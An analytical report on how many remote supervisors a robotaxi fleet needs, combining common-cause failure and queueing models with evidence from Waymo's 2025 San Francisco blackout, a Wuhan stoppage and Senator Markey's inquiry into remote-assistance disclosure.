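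*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives a typical β of 1 to 10 percent for well-designed backup equipment. The value is higher for machines that share an environment, design or maintenance, as the cars in a fleet do.

These percentages describe equipment that rarely fails, so they do not apply to routine requests for help. Each car in the invented fleet makes 4,380 requests a year. If 1 percent of those requests came from events that stopped every car, the whole fleet would stop about 44 times a year. One such stop a year corresponds to a β of 0.02 percent.

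The beta factor model also assumes that a failure stops either one machine or all of them. The Marshall–Olkin model allows for failures of any size by giving every possible group of machines its own independent Poisson stream of shocks. Two cars need three rates, one for each car alone and one for both together. For 3,000 cars, the number of possible groups has more than 900 digits, so engineers use simplified versions. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks arrive at a steady average rate and each machine has the same chance *p* of failing in a shock. The event that stops 600 of 3,000 cars is roughly a shock with *p* = 0.2.

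*Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (Picoco and Rychkov, 2024) applies a version with both partial and total shocks to four emergency diesel generators at a nuclear plant. Each generator fails independently about once in 880 hours of running. A partial shock occurs about once in 11,500 hours and gives each generator a 49 percent chance of failing. A total shock, which disables all four, occurs about once in 490,000 hours.

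Estimating such rates requires records of how many machines failed in each event. The alpha-factor model summarises these records as the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one machine, exactly two, and so on. In the generator data, 98.7 percent of events involved one generator and 0.15 percent involved all four. A fleet operator could produce the same summary by grouping its requests by cause. The rates of the largest events would be the hardest to estimate. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), engineers generally have plenty of data on a machine's total failure rate but very little on failures with a common cause.

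The share of requests that have a shared cause is not enough on its own to set staffing. Suppose 1 percent of the invented fleet's requests come from shocks that each stop the same number of cars.

| Cars stopped by each shock | Average time between shocks | Staff to clear in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 minutes | 52 |
| 60 | 4 hours | 62 |
| 600 | 40 hours | 170 |

The 67 supervisors already on duty are enough for the first two cases but far too few for the third. Lagos and Ávila find a similar spread when they compare models of 30 components. In each model, 20 percent of a component's failures come from events that also disable any given other component, but the average number of components lost in the first failure event ranges from 1.2 to 6 across the models.

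### When the stops are spread out

Failures with a common cause don't have to happen at the same time. In Picoco and Rychkov's model, a shock makes the generators fail at various points over the rest of the study period. Similarly, cars in a power cut may stop one by one as they reach dark traffic signals.

If the 600 requests came evenly over 30 minutes, the desk would receive 45 requests a minute in total and clear 33.5. The queue would grow to about 345 cars and then take another 41 minutes to clear. The total would still be 71 minutes, because the work is the same and every supervisor is busy throughout. But the longest queue and the average wait would both be much shorter than when all the cars stop at once.

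Replacing *T* in the staffing formula with the 30 minutes over which the requests arrive gives 90 supervisors, enough to prevent this queue by handling the extra requests as they come in. That figure covers only the average rate, so a few cars would still wait because of ordinary variation.

### Cars that ask again

In these calculations, each stopped car sends one request for help, but during a power cut a car may need help again at the next dark signal. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes send a supervisor a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The company introduced these checks early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages, but they produced the backlog in San Francisco in December 2025.

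Suppose each of the 600 affected cars drives for 8 minutes between requests, instead of the usual 118. If each request takes two minutes to resolve, each car occupies a supervisor for a fifth of the time, so the 600 cars occupy 120 supervisors on average. The rest of the fleet occupies another 40. The desk therefore needs more than 160 supervisors while the power is off, whatever the deadline for clearing the first requests.

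With 67 supervisors, the backlog lasts as long as the outage. The backlog stops growing once each request waits about 25 minutes, because cars in the queue cannot make new requests. An affected car would then drive for 8 of every 35 minutes. The same supervisors could keep up with about 90 affected cars, so a rule that causes no trouble in a small outage can overwhelm them in a large one.

A stopped car might also repeat a request that nobody has answered. Computer engineers call this problem a retry storm. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues simulated a server that could process 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. Any request still unanswered after four steps was sent again. The server recovered from a small surge in demand but never caught up after a larger one, because it kept spending time on copies of requests it had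 already answered. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which queues stay full long after the original cause has gone.

The invented desk could fail in this way if cars repeated their requests every ten minutes and supervisors spent two minutes on each copy. If a shock stopped 200 cars, waits would stay under six minutes, so no car would repeat its request and the backlog would clear in 24 minutes. If it stopped 600, waits would exceed ten minutes and every new request would arrive at least twice. The desk would then receive at least 50 requests a minute but could clear only 33.5, so the queue would keep growing after the original problem was over.

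Preventing this with staff alone would take about 109 supervisors, enough to reach every stopped car within ten minutes. Software that recognised the copies would prevent it with no extra staff. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that answering original requests before repeated ones can also remove the problem. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have caused "spiraling delays" in the San Francisco event, beyond those from a shortage of capacity alone. Smith bases this on a weakness observed across the industry.

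### Cars that block other cars

A stopped car can also trap others from the same fleet, which then need help too. Suppose each waiting car traps one more every *m* minutes on average. The backlog of 600 then gains 600/*m* cars a minute and loses 8.5, so it grows from the start if *m* is less than 600/8.5, or about 71 minutes. This is how long the desk would take to clear the backlog if no more cars were trapped. In general, a backlog grows from the start if *m* is less than this clearing time.

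More supervisors therefore clear the queue faster and leave less time for waiting cars to trap others. If each waiting car trapped another every two hours, and other requests continued at 25 a minute, the clearing time would rise from 71 minutes to about 106 with 67 supervisors, but only from 10 minutes to 10.4 with 170. If each trapped another every hour, 67 supervisors would never catch up, while 170 would need 11 minutes.

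These figures depend on supervisors being able to free any car at any time. If the 600 cars stood in 60 lines of ten and each had to wait for the one in front, supervisors could work on only 60 of them at once. Clearing the lines would take at least 20 minutes however many supervisors were on duty, so the ten-minute deadline would be impossible to meet. Having more than about 110 supervisors would not help.

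### What a yearly average leaves out

The hypothetical fleet makes about 13.1 million requests a year. With 67 supervisors, 1.41 percent of requests have to wait because of ordinary variation. One shock that stops 600 cars adds about 2,300 waits, including those of ordinary requests caught in the queue, and raises the yearly figure to 1.43 percent. But 97 percent of the cars stopped by the shock have to wait, as does nearly every car that asks for help in the following 69 minutes.

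On the day it happens, the shock adds about 6 percentage points to the share of requests that wait, but it adds only 0.2 points over that month and 0.02 points over the year. With 69 supervisors, ordinary variation makes 0.69 percent of requests wait, so the desk could have about 19 such shocks in a year and still meet a 1 percent target.

The average wait responds more strongly. One event creates almost as much waiting as a year of ordinary variation. This nearly doubles the average, but only from 0.10 to 0.19 seconds, which would hardly worry a manager. A target that covers shocks has to specify the event, for example by requiring the desk to clear 600 stopped vehicles within ten minutes.

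Ordinary cost comparisons would not lead a company to set such a target. Raising the desk from 67 supervisors to 170 all year round adds about 900,000 hours of work. If the shock happens once a year, the extra staff prevent about 660 hours of waiting: 300 after the shock and 360 from ordinary variation during the rest of the year. The increase would therefore pay for itself only if an hour of waiting cost at least 1,400 times as much as an hour of a supervisor's time, or about 230 times as much with one shock a month. The extra staff might still be justified if the waiting cars were blocking ambulances, but not if they were only late.

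## How handling times change under pressure

The calculations so far assume that a supervisor takes two minutes per request however long the queue is. After the shock that stopped 600 of the invented fleet's vehicles, the 67 supervisors reduced the backlog by only 8.5 vehicles a minute. A small change in handling time would greatly change that rate, and therefore how long the backlog takes to clear.

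| Handling time (minutes) | Requests handled per minute | Time to clear 600 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44.7 | 31 minutes |
| 1.8 | 37.2 | 49 minutes |
| 2 | 33.5 | 71 minutes |
| 2.2 | 30.5 | 110 minutes |
| 2.5 | 26.8 | 5.6 hours |
| 3 | 22.3 | never |

If each request takes three minutes, the offered load rises from 50 to 75. A desk of 67 supervisors can no longer keep up, and its backlog grows by 2.7 vehicles a minute. Clearing the 600 vehicles within ten minutes would take 255 supervisors instead of 170.

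### Where the 70 percent limit comes from

Cummings and Mitchell write that operators who are busy more than 70 percent of the time perform significantly worse. They cite a 1983 textbook by Rouse, Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers, and a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain.

Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, summarise two studies. In the first, Schmidt used simulated air traffic control to measure how long tasks take, and found that the average delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65 to 75 percent. In the second, by Cummings and Guerlain, people redirected cruise missiles in flight, and their performance fell significantly when utilisation exceeded 70 percent. A 2010 experiment with drones and planning software found a similar limit.

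Delay rises with utilisation in any queue, so Schmidt's result does not show that people slow down. If requests and handling times are random, the average wait for a single supervisor is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average handling time, where *u* is utilisation. That multiple is 1.9 at 65 percent utilisation and 3.0 at 75 percent, even if the supervisor never tires. In a large pool of supervisors, the same utilisation causes hardly any delay. The missile experiment is better evidence of a human limit, because it measured performance.

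Lee and colleagues ran their own test with 28 people from a student community, none of whom had worked in air traffic control. Participants set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. They had breaks of 7.5 to 30 seconds, each followed by 75 to 240 seconds of continuous work. The researchers measured utilisation from the start of the latest break, so it started between 33 and 66 percent and rose to about 90 percent.

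Errors rose roughly linearly with utilisation, from about 28 percent of decisions at the lowest level to 36 percent at the highest. The fitted line has no jump at 70 percent. Longer stretches of work were no worse on average than shorter ones, and errors did not build up over trials of up to 20 minutes. However, utilisation always rose with time since the last break, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also didn't measure speed, and because everyone averaged about 90 percent utilisation, it didn't compare lightly and heavily loaded sessions.

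In a larger simulator study of 74 people, *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when supervisors were busier. Adding this relationship to a computer model improved its predictions of how other teams would perform. But these waits came from slow switching of attention, like the waits from lost awareness in the earlier drone experiments, and do not show that each job took longer once it had begun.

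Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, had 48 novices control simulated robots that searched for bombs and mines. In the harder task, people working in pairs each controlled over 35 percent fewer robots than people working alone. They answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27 percent less time pressure. They found about 15 mines each, compared with 28 for people working alone, which Whetten and colleagues attribute to the remaining mines being harder to find. The lighter load clearly left people with spare attention, but it is less clear whether the robots got better help.

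The evidence supports the general view that heavy workloads harm performance. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a review of air traffic control, reaches the same conclusion, and adds that very low workloads need attention too. The exact figure of 70 percent is much less certain, and treating it as a rule would have a large effect on big fleets:

| Vehicles | Offered load | Staff for a 1% chance of waiting | Staff for 70% utilisation |
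|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 68 | 72 |
| 30,000 | 500 | 555 | 715 |

The limit makes no difference to the smallest desk, whose supervisors already have plenty of spare time. On the larger desks it caps the number of vehicles per supervisor at 42, so the savings from pooling stop there. A desk staffed for bursts would usually meet the limit on average but exceed it during each burst. Its supervisors might be busy 57 percent of the time over a month but 100 percent during a storm.

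### A person whose speed depends on recent work

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, model this kind of change. They describe a person's state by a number *x* between 0, for someone who has long been idle, and 1, for someone who has long been busy without a break. It changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = (*b* − *x*)/θ

where *b* is 1 while the person works and 0 while they rest, and θ sets how far back recent work matters. If θ is 30 minutes, a fully rested supervisor who starts working continuously reaches 0.63 after half an hour and 0.86 after an hour.

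The time a job takes depends on the value of *x* when the person starts it. An earlier experiment by the same group found a U-shaped curve, in which people were slow after being either idle or very busy. This fits the Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology, which holds that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines.

A dispatcher can influence the person's speed only by choosing when to hand over the next job. Suppose the dispatcher always waits until *x* has fallen back to the same level. If a job started at that level takes *S* minutes, the full cycle of work and rest takes

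θ × ln(1 + (e^(*S*/θ) − 1)/*x*)

The best level is the one that makes this cycle shortest. Savla and Frazzoli prove that no other schedule can keep up with a higher request rate, and that a threshold rule achieves this maximum. Under this rule, the person gets a job whenever *x* is at or below the best level and otherwise rests, even if jobs are waiting.

For the invented desk, suppose a request takes two minutes when *x* is at most 0.85, rising linearly to three minutes at *x* = 1. A supervisor who never rests takes three minutes per request and handles 20 an hour, while one who rests for about 20 seconds after each request still takes two minutes per request and handles 25.6 an hour.

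Rest increases output only if handling time rises steeply as *x* approaches 1. If it rose evenly from two minutes at *x* = 0 to three at *x* = 1, working without a break would still clear the most requests. The theorem also covers only one person, with jobs that arrive at regular intervals. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes later work on finding schedules that keep the queue stable while minimizing the share of time the person spends working.

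### A backlog that outlasts its cause

If the invented curve applies to all 67 supervisors, a temporary shock can do lasting damage. On an ordinary day they are busy 75 percent of the time, so each request still takes them two minutes. Suppose stopped cars make no new requests until they get help.

If a shock stops 200 cars, the queue clears in about 20 minutes, before the supervisors have slowed down much. If it stops 600, the number of waiting cars falls below 200 in the first hour or so. By then the supervisors have worked so long without a break that they need nearly three minutes per request, and the queue starts to grow again. It levels off at about 300 cars, each waiting about 13 minutes, and only because the fleet sends fewer requests when so many cars are stopped.

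The desk then stays in this condition even though nothing else has gone wrong. The same 67 people and 3,000 cars can run with almost no waiting or stay permanently behind, depending on what happened earlier. The retry storm described above has the same effect, but here it occurs even if no car repeats a request.

The threshold rule would prevent this. The supervisors would work without a break for the first 16 minutes and then rest for 20 seconds after each request. This would clear the backlog in about an hour and a half, compared with 56 minutes if nobody ever slowed down. Without the rests the queue would never clear, though a manager might find it hard to let people rest while hundreds of cars wait. Replacing the tired supervisors with 67 rested ones would also work, clearing the 300 waiting cars in about half an hour.

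None of this happens if handling time stays below about 2.7 minutes under continuous work. No fleet operator has published figures showing whether it does.

### Hospital staff who worked faster

People may also speed up when they see a queue. *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* (KC and Terwiesch, 2009) used hospital records of staff who move patients between departments and of patients recovering from heart and chest surgery. When the transport staff's load rose by 20 percent, the average trip became 30 seconds shorter. A 10 percent rise in the surgical unit's load shortened a patient's stay by two days.

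Surgical patients went home sooner at first, but after long periods of high load they stayed longer, and more of them died. Even during the initial improvement, patients who went home early were slightly more likely to die.

These records cover people doing their ordinary jobs, so they are better evidence of how people behave at work than an experiment with students in a simulator. They are less useful for estimating the size of the effect at a support desk. A surgical stay lasts days and depends on many people's decisions, while a remote request may last seconds. The transport work is closer, but being able to push a bed faster doesn't mean someone can understand a road scene faster.

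Still, if supervisors cut their handling time by 10 percent during the 600-car backlog, they would clear it in 49 minutes instead of 71. A company would have to check that they were not working faster by approving plans they had barely looked at.

### Predicting when a supervisor is overloaded

In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, NASA researchers Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson tried to predict supervisors' workload from how they responded to a problem affecting more than one drone. Each participant supervised 12 simulated food-delivery drones. In each 15-minute trial, two temporary no-fly zones appeared, each blocking the routes of either two or four drones, which the participant had to redirect. Twelve people took part, all certified drone pilots or US Air Force pilots, but the analysis covered only the last ten because the researchers changed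 the scenarios after the first two participants.

After each trial, the pilots rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict whether each rating fell above or below the median. It was right 76 percent of the time for effort, 75 percent for mental demand, 66 percent for time pressure and 64 percent for frustration. Guessing would be right about half the time. The time until the pilot sent the first new route helped predict all four ratings. Chandarana and colleagues note that this includes the time the pilot needs to refocus attention.

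The accuracy figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried every subset of seven measurements with each of nine ways of dividing the data, or 1,143 models for each rating, and reported the best. Because of pandemic restrictions, the pilots spoke their commands to a researcher who operated the controls, so the timings include that conversation. The model also predicts how hard the work felt rather than how much longer each request took.

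Chandarana and colleagues hope to run such models in real time and suggest moving some drones to another operator when one is overloaded. That would help if one operator happened to get many requests in a short time, but after an event that affected every operator's drones at once, the other operators would be just as busy.

### Many vehicles with the same problem

A shared cause can also make each request quicker to handle. In half of the NASA trials, the software suggested new routes for all the drones affected by a no-fly zone, so the pilot did not have to plan each one from scratch. The suggestions did not account for terrain, though, and a quarter of the affected drones also needed a change of altitude.

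At the same proportion, the invented fleet would still save a lot of time. Suppose one detour works for 450 of the 600 stopped cars, and the other 150 need two minutes each. The 17 spare supervisors would finish in about 18 minutes instead of 71, but one wrong answer would now reach 450 cars.

Even without a group command, supervisors may get faster as they handle the same problem repeatedly. If the average handling time fell to 30 seconds per car, the 17 spare supervisors would also need about 18 minutes to clear the 600 cars. How much each supervisor learns depends on how the desk assigns the requests. Each would handle about nine stopped cars if all 67 supervisors shared them, but about 35 if 17 supervisors took them all and left ordinary requests to the other 50.

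Specialising in this way makes the stopped cars wait longer if learning is slow. If each case took two minutes, the last stopped car would wait 69 minutes for a specialist, compared with 17 if the whole desk answered calls in order of arrival. Specialists shorten the wait for stopped cars only if the average handling time falls below about 30 seconds. That seems more plausible for hundreds of cars at the same closed road than for cars stopped at different junctions. A shared cause can also make every case difficult, since handling times within a batch tend to rise or fall together.

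## Evidence from fleets in service

No company has published enough about its remote support to test these models properly. The public record consists of a few staffing figures, some letters to a senator, and documents about one evening's disruption in San Francisco.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

On 17 February 2026, Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Each week, the fleet was driving more than four million miles and giving more than 400,000 rides.

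Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the cars can get at most about 1.8 minutes of human help per ride on average. The website Human Progress took the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input, and this limit supports that. But the ratio doesn't measure how much of that time the agents spend helping cars, which could be nearly all of it or hardly any.

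The table shows three desks of 70 people with invented loads and a handling time of two minutes. The waits come from Erlang C, and the last column from the clearing-time formula.

| Offered load | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Time to clear 600 stopped cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | almost none | 24 minutes |
| 50 | 71% | 0.5% | 60 minutes |
| 65 | 93% | 44% | 4 hours |

The 70 agents also cannot all answer every type of request. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, software matches each request with an agent certified for that type. The 70 include the Event Response Team, senior staff in the United States who deal with collisions, police and towing. Breaks may reduce the number available further. At May Mobility, agents spend just under seven hours of an eight-and-a-quarter-hour day answering requests. If Waymo's 70 included people on breaks in the same proportion, about 59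 would be available.

But the 3,000 vehicles are not all driving at once. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, which is a guess, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent.

Waymo's fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). No newer count of agents seems to be public. At one agent per 43 vehicles, the planned 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents. Waymo's letter suggests that the company expects to need fewer, because its software improvements keep reducing requests per mile. But fewer requests on ordinary days would not necessarily reduce the number of cars that a power cut stops.

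### What the companies did not tell Senator Markey

Senator Markey wrote to each of the seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions, and none would disclose how often its staff intervene. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published that finding on 31 March, when Markey also asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and announced plans for a bill that would include reporting requirements.

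Waymo replied that the figures were trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as commercial confidentiality. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, and Tesla's reply did not address the question. May Mobility argued that its rate changes continually and that companies' figures are not comparable.

May Mobility has a point, because an old request rate could be a poor guide to a current fleet. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 percent now. Moving into new cities can also change the mix of requests. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no scripted response for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Request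 figures that include dates and are broken down by cause and city would solve much of this problem.

Senator Edward J. Markey also asked how long vehicles wait for a person, on average and at worst. The companies that gave figures mostly reported transmission delays instead, which his office compared and found to average between 100 and 300 milliseconds in most cases. Waymo added that the average time from request to response, including the agent's review, is "a matter of seconds", but it gave no worst case. The average could be a few seconds even if vehicles waited a very long time on one evening a year.

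According to Waymo's letter, its cars may request advice even when they could confidently proceed, which may help explain why they resolve most requests before an agent answers. This probably reduces agents' workload, but by less than the number of such requests suggests, because an agent may already be studying the scene when the car moves off.

It also creates a hidden risk. Suppose nine in ten requests normally resolve before an agent starts work, and the company staffs its desk for the remaining tenth. If the cars then encounter a situation they can't resolve on their own, the same number of requests creates ten times as much work for agents.

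### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Most of the detail comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) submitted its account on 30 January. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, replied two weeks later on behalf of the emergency services in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two filings.

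| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic signals begin to go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to confirm dark signals rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
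| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to another fire and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, sometimes after asking an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Most requests resolve on their own, but according to Waymo's filing, a car that asks for this confirmation waits until an agent responds. A spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed the responses.

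The table shows roughly how much the concentration of requests could matter. It gives the average number of agents that requests would keep busy if each of 7,000 crossings needed one answer. The actual number of requests could have been lower, because cars asked at only some signals, or higher, because a car could ask and then fail to cross.

| Arrival of requests | 30 seconds each | Two minutes each |
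|---|---|---|
| All 7,000 spread over 11 hours | 5 | 21 |
| Half of them within one hour | 29 | 117 |

The work would occupy a small part of a team of remote supervisors like Waymo's if it were spread over the day, but could exceed the whole team's capacity if it were concentrated in the early evening. The team also had other cities to serve. Waymo has not published the handling time or hourly counts needed to tell how close the real event came to either case.

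According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve the car.

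That is nearly two stops per vehicle, so at least some cars stopped more than once, as expected if they had to ask for help again at the next dark signal. However, Waymo says the total also includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. It has not published a figure for a normal Saturday, so the size of the increase is unknown.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes it undercounted because staff were too busy to write reports. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one driverless car, and a resident told Fortune about five Waymos crowding one junction. Some requests for help may therefore have come in small batches within the larger burst.

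The most important missing figure is the length of the stops. The cars were stationary for a total of 80 hours if the stops averaged three minutes, or about 400 hours if they averaged 15. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first also withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo later released that number in the January filing.

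### Too few people, a poor signal or a late decision

Waymo's own account supports the explanation that it had too few people to answer calls for help. Koopman told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars, because the company could not help so many cars at once.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in remote assistance requests. But the line had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. This suggests Waymo had little spare capacity for emergencies even before the blackout.

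Others blamed poor connections. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that staff at robotics and self-driving companies speculated that this had cut the cars off from their remote agents. The LightSource article treats a Waymo spokesperson's comment as apparent confirmation, but the quoted words mention only that some cars "sought additional context".

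Lost connections are unlikely to be the main cause. The spike in requests implies that many connections were working, because a car that cannot reach the remote supervisors cannot send them a request. Waymo also does not mention lost connections in its filing. A weak signal could still have slowed the video and made each request take longer to handle, and small increases in handling time make a backlog much slower to clear.

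The third explanation is that Waymo suspended its service too late. Koopman argued that the company should have suspended it as soon as the cars started having problems. By 5 p.m., some signals had been dark for five hours. Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable difficulty in the first hours, but the city's emergency management director told the hearing that problems began almost immediately. Both accounts could be true if a few cars blocked streets before the desk as a whole fell behind.

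Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told the hearing that the company let trips continue at first so that riders could reach their destinations. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo decided to suspend service around the time it learned that PG&E's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic.

An earlier suspension would probably have helped by leaving fewer cars on the road when requests surged, but it would not have ended the trouble immediately. Reports to the city peaked after the suspension, when many cars still had to reach a depot or a parking place, possibly through more dark signals.

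The shortage of staff and the late decision both mattered because the cars were programmed to wait for confirmation. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, and its product director Chinmay Jain said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Another new system alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

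These changes reduce the number of requests, which is cheaper than keeping enough people on duty to answer them all. They also take effect faster than calling in staff. Only 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension, so anyone who took an hour to log in would have missed the worst of it. But the blackout setting solves only one known problem. After an earthquake, cars might face debris, closed roads and evacuation traffic, and a single instruction to the fleet might not be enough.

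More agents on duty at 5 p.m. would very likely have shortened the waits for confirmation. They would have helped less with the cars that someone had to collect, which formed a separate queue, handled by people on the street, and took much longer each. If Waymo had ten crews and each car took half an hour, collecting 63 cars would take more than three hours. First responders moved some cars, which took them away from emergencies.

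### The stoppage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan after a "system failure". The fault seems to have been in the system itself, whereas the cars in San Francisco had working software and were waiting for human help.

Whether more staff could have helped depends on which part failed. If each car needed only an answer, a fairly small team could have handled them, since 17 spare supervisors taking two minutes per car would clear 100 cars in 12 minutes. If the network or central computers failed, the supervisors may have lost contact with the cars, in which case adding supervisors would not have helped until engineers fixed the fault.

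If the fault was in the cars' own software, the result would depend on what a supervisor can do remotely. Tesla's letter to Markey lists system reboots among the commands its operators can send, but a supervisor limited to giving advice could not restart a car that was unable to act on it. No detailed official account of the cause in Wuhan seems to be public, so the event can't be used to estimate how many supervisors a fleet needs.

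### Ratios and response times in rules

Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. This account is second-hand, and the rule's exact wording matters because assigning three cars to each operator is different from having a pool of operators share all the cars at the same ratio.

For the invented fleet, a shared pool at that ratio would have 1,000 supervisors for a load of 50, so they would be busy 5 percent of the time. If a shock stopped 600 cars, all of them could get help at once. The rule would therefore protect well against a mass stall, but not against a fault that cut off the supervisors. It would require about 15 times the staff that Erlang C requires for a 1 percent chance of waiting.

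The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Companies keep their ratios private. In its letter to Markey, Waymo listed operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, although it also disclosed the 70 agents and the 3,000 vehicles. Two weeks later, the company declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio or when it would increase capacity.

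A rule can instead limit how long people wait. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood discussed a new state law on how driverless-car companies must respond to emergency services. He contrasted "the 30 seconds that the law requires" with the 50 minutes that city staff had spent waiting, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Such a limit leaves staffing to the company, which makes more sense than a fixed ratio if request rates keep changing. To make any difference in a blackout, the limit would have to apply during disasters as well as on average days.

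San Francisco wants companies to prepare emergency plans that scale with their fleets and to test those plans in joint exercises with the city. Missy Cummings, who has measured in experiments how long drones wait for human attention, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the blackout showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

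### The records needed to fit the models

Fitting the models would require a log with one entry for each request, including those that no agent answered. The table lists the log's main contents.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Time of the request, to the second | Calculates the index of dispersion and separates batches from slower bursts |
| Place and cause | Groups related requests and gives the size of each batch or shock |
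| Times when a supervisor starts and finishes | Gives the wait and the handling time, and shows whether people slow down under pressure |
| Outcome | Separates answered requests from those that resolved themselves or led to a retrieval |
| Supervisors on duty and certified for the task | Gives the utilisation and the real staffing buffer |

Each repeated request would also need a link to the original. Otherwise, five requests from one car about the same obstacle would look like requests from five cars.

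The companies already collect much of this data, but they treat it as confidential. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, Motional measures how long it takes to connect and resolve a request, and May Mobility keeps a database of its interactions.

Even a perfect log from one company would leave the frequency of mass stalls uncertain. If mass stalls occur independently at a steady rate, a company that goes three years without one can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below one a year. Pooling records from several companies and cities would narrow the range faster than waiting for one company to collect more data, if they all recorded causes in the same way.

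The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report stoppages, and these reports are the closest thing to such a log. They leave out any request that an agent answers within two minutes, which may be nearly all requests on a normal day. They also include stops caused by ordinary traffic. SFMTA complains that it cannot see how long Waymo's stops last or where they happen, because the company claims confidentiality for the detailed reports.

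Disengagement reports, which Goodall used to estimate request rates, are a worse substitute. They are an unreliable guide to how often driverless cars ask for help, and they can't show how long a remote supervisor would take to understand the scene and reply. Most importantly, the test driver who takes over is already in the car, so no queue can form. If all 829 Waymo cars had carried test drivers during the blackout, the reports might have shown a cluster of disengagements at dark signals, but each driver would have driven through without waiting for help.
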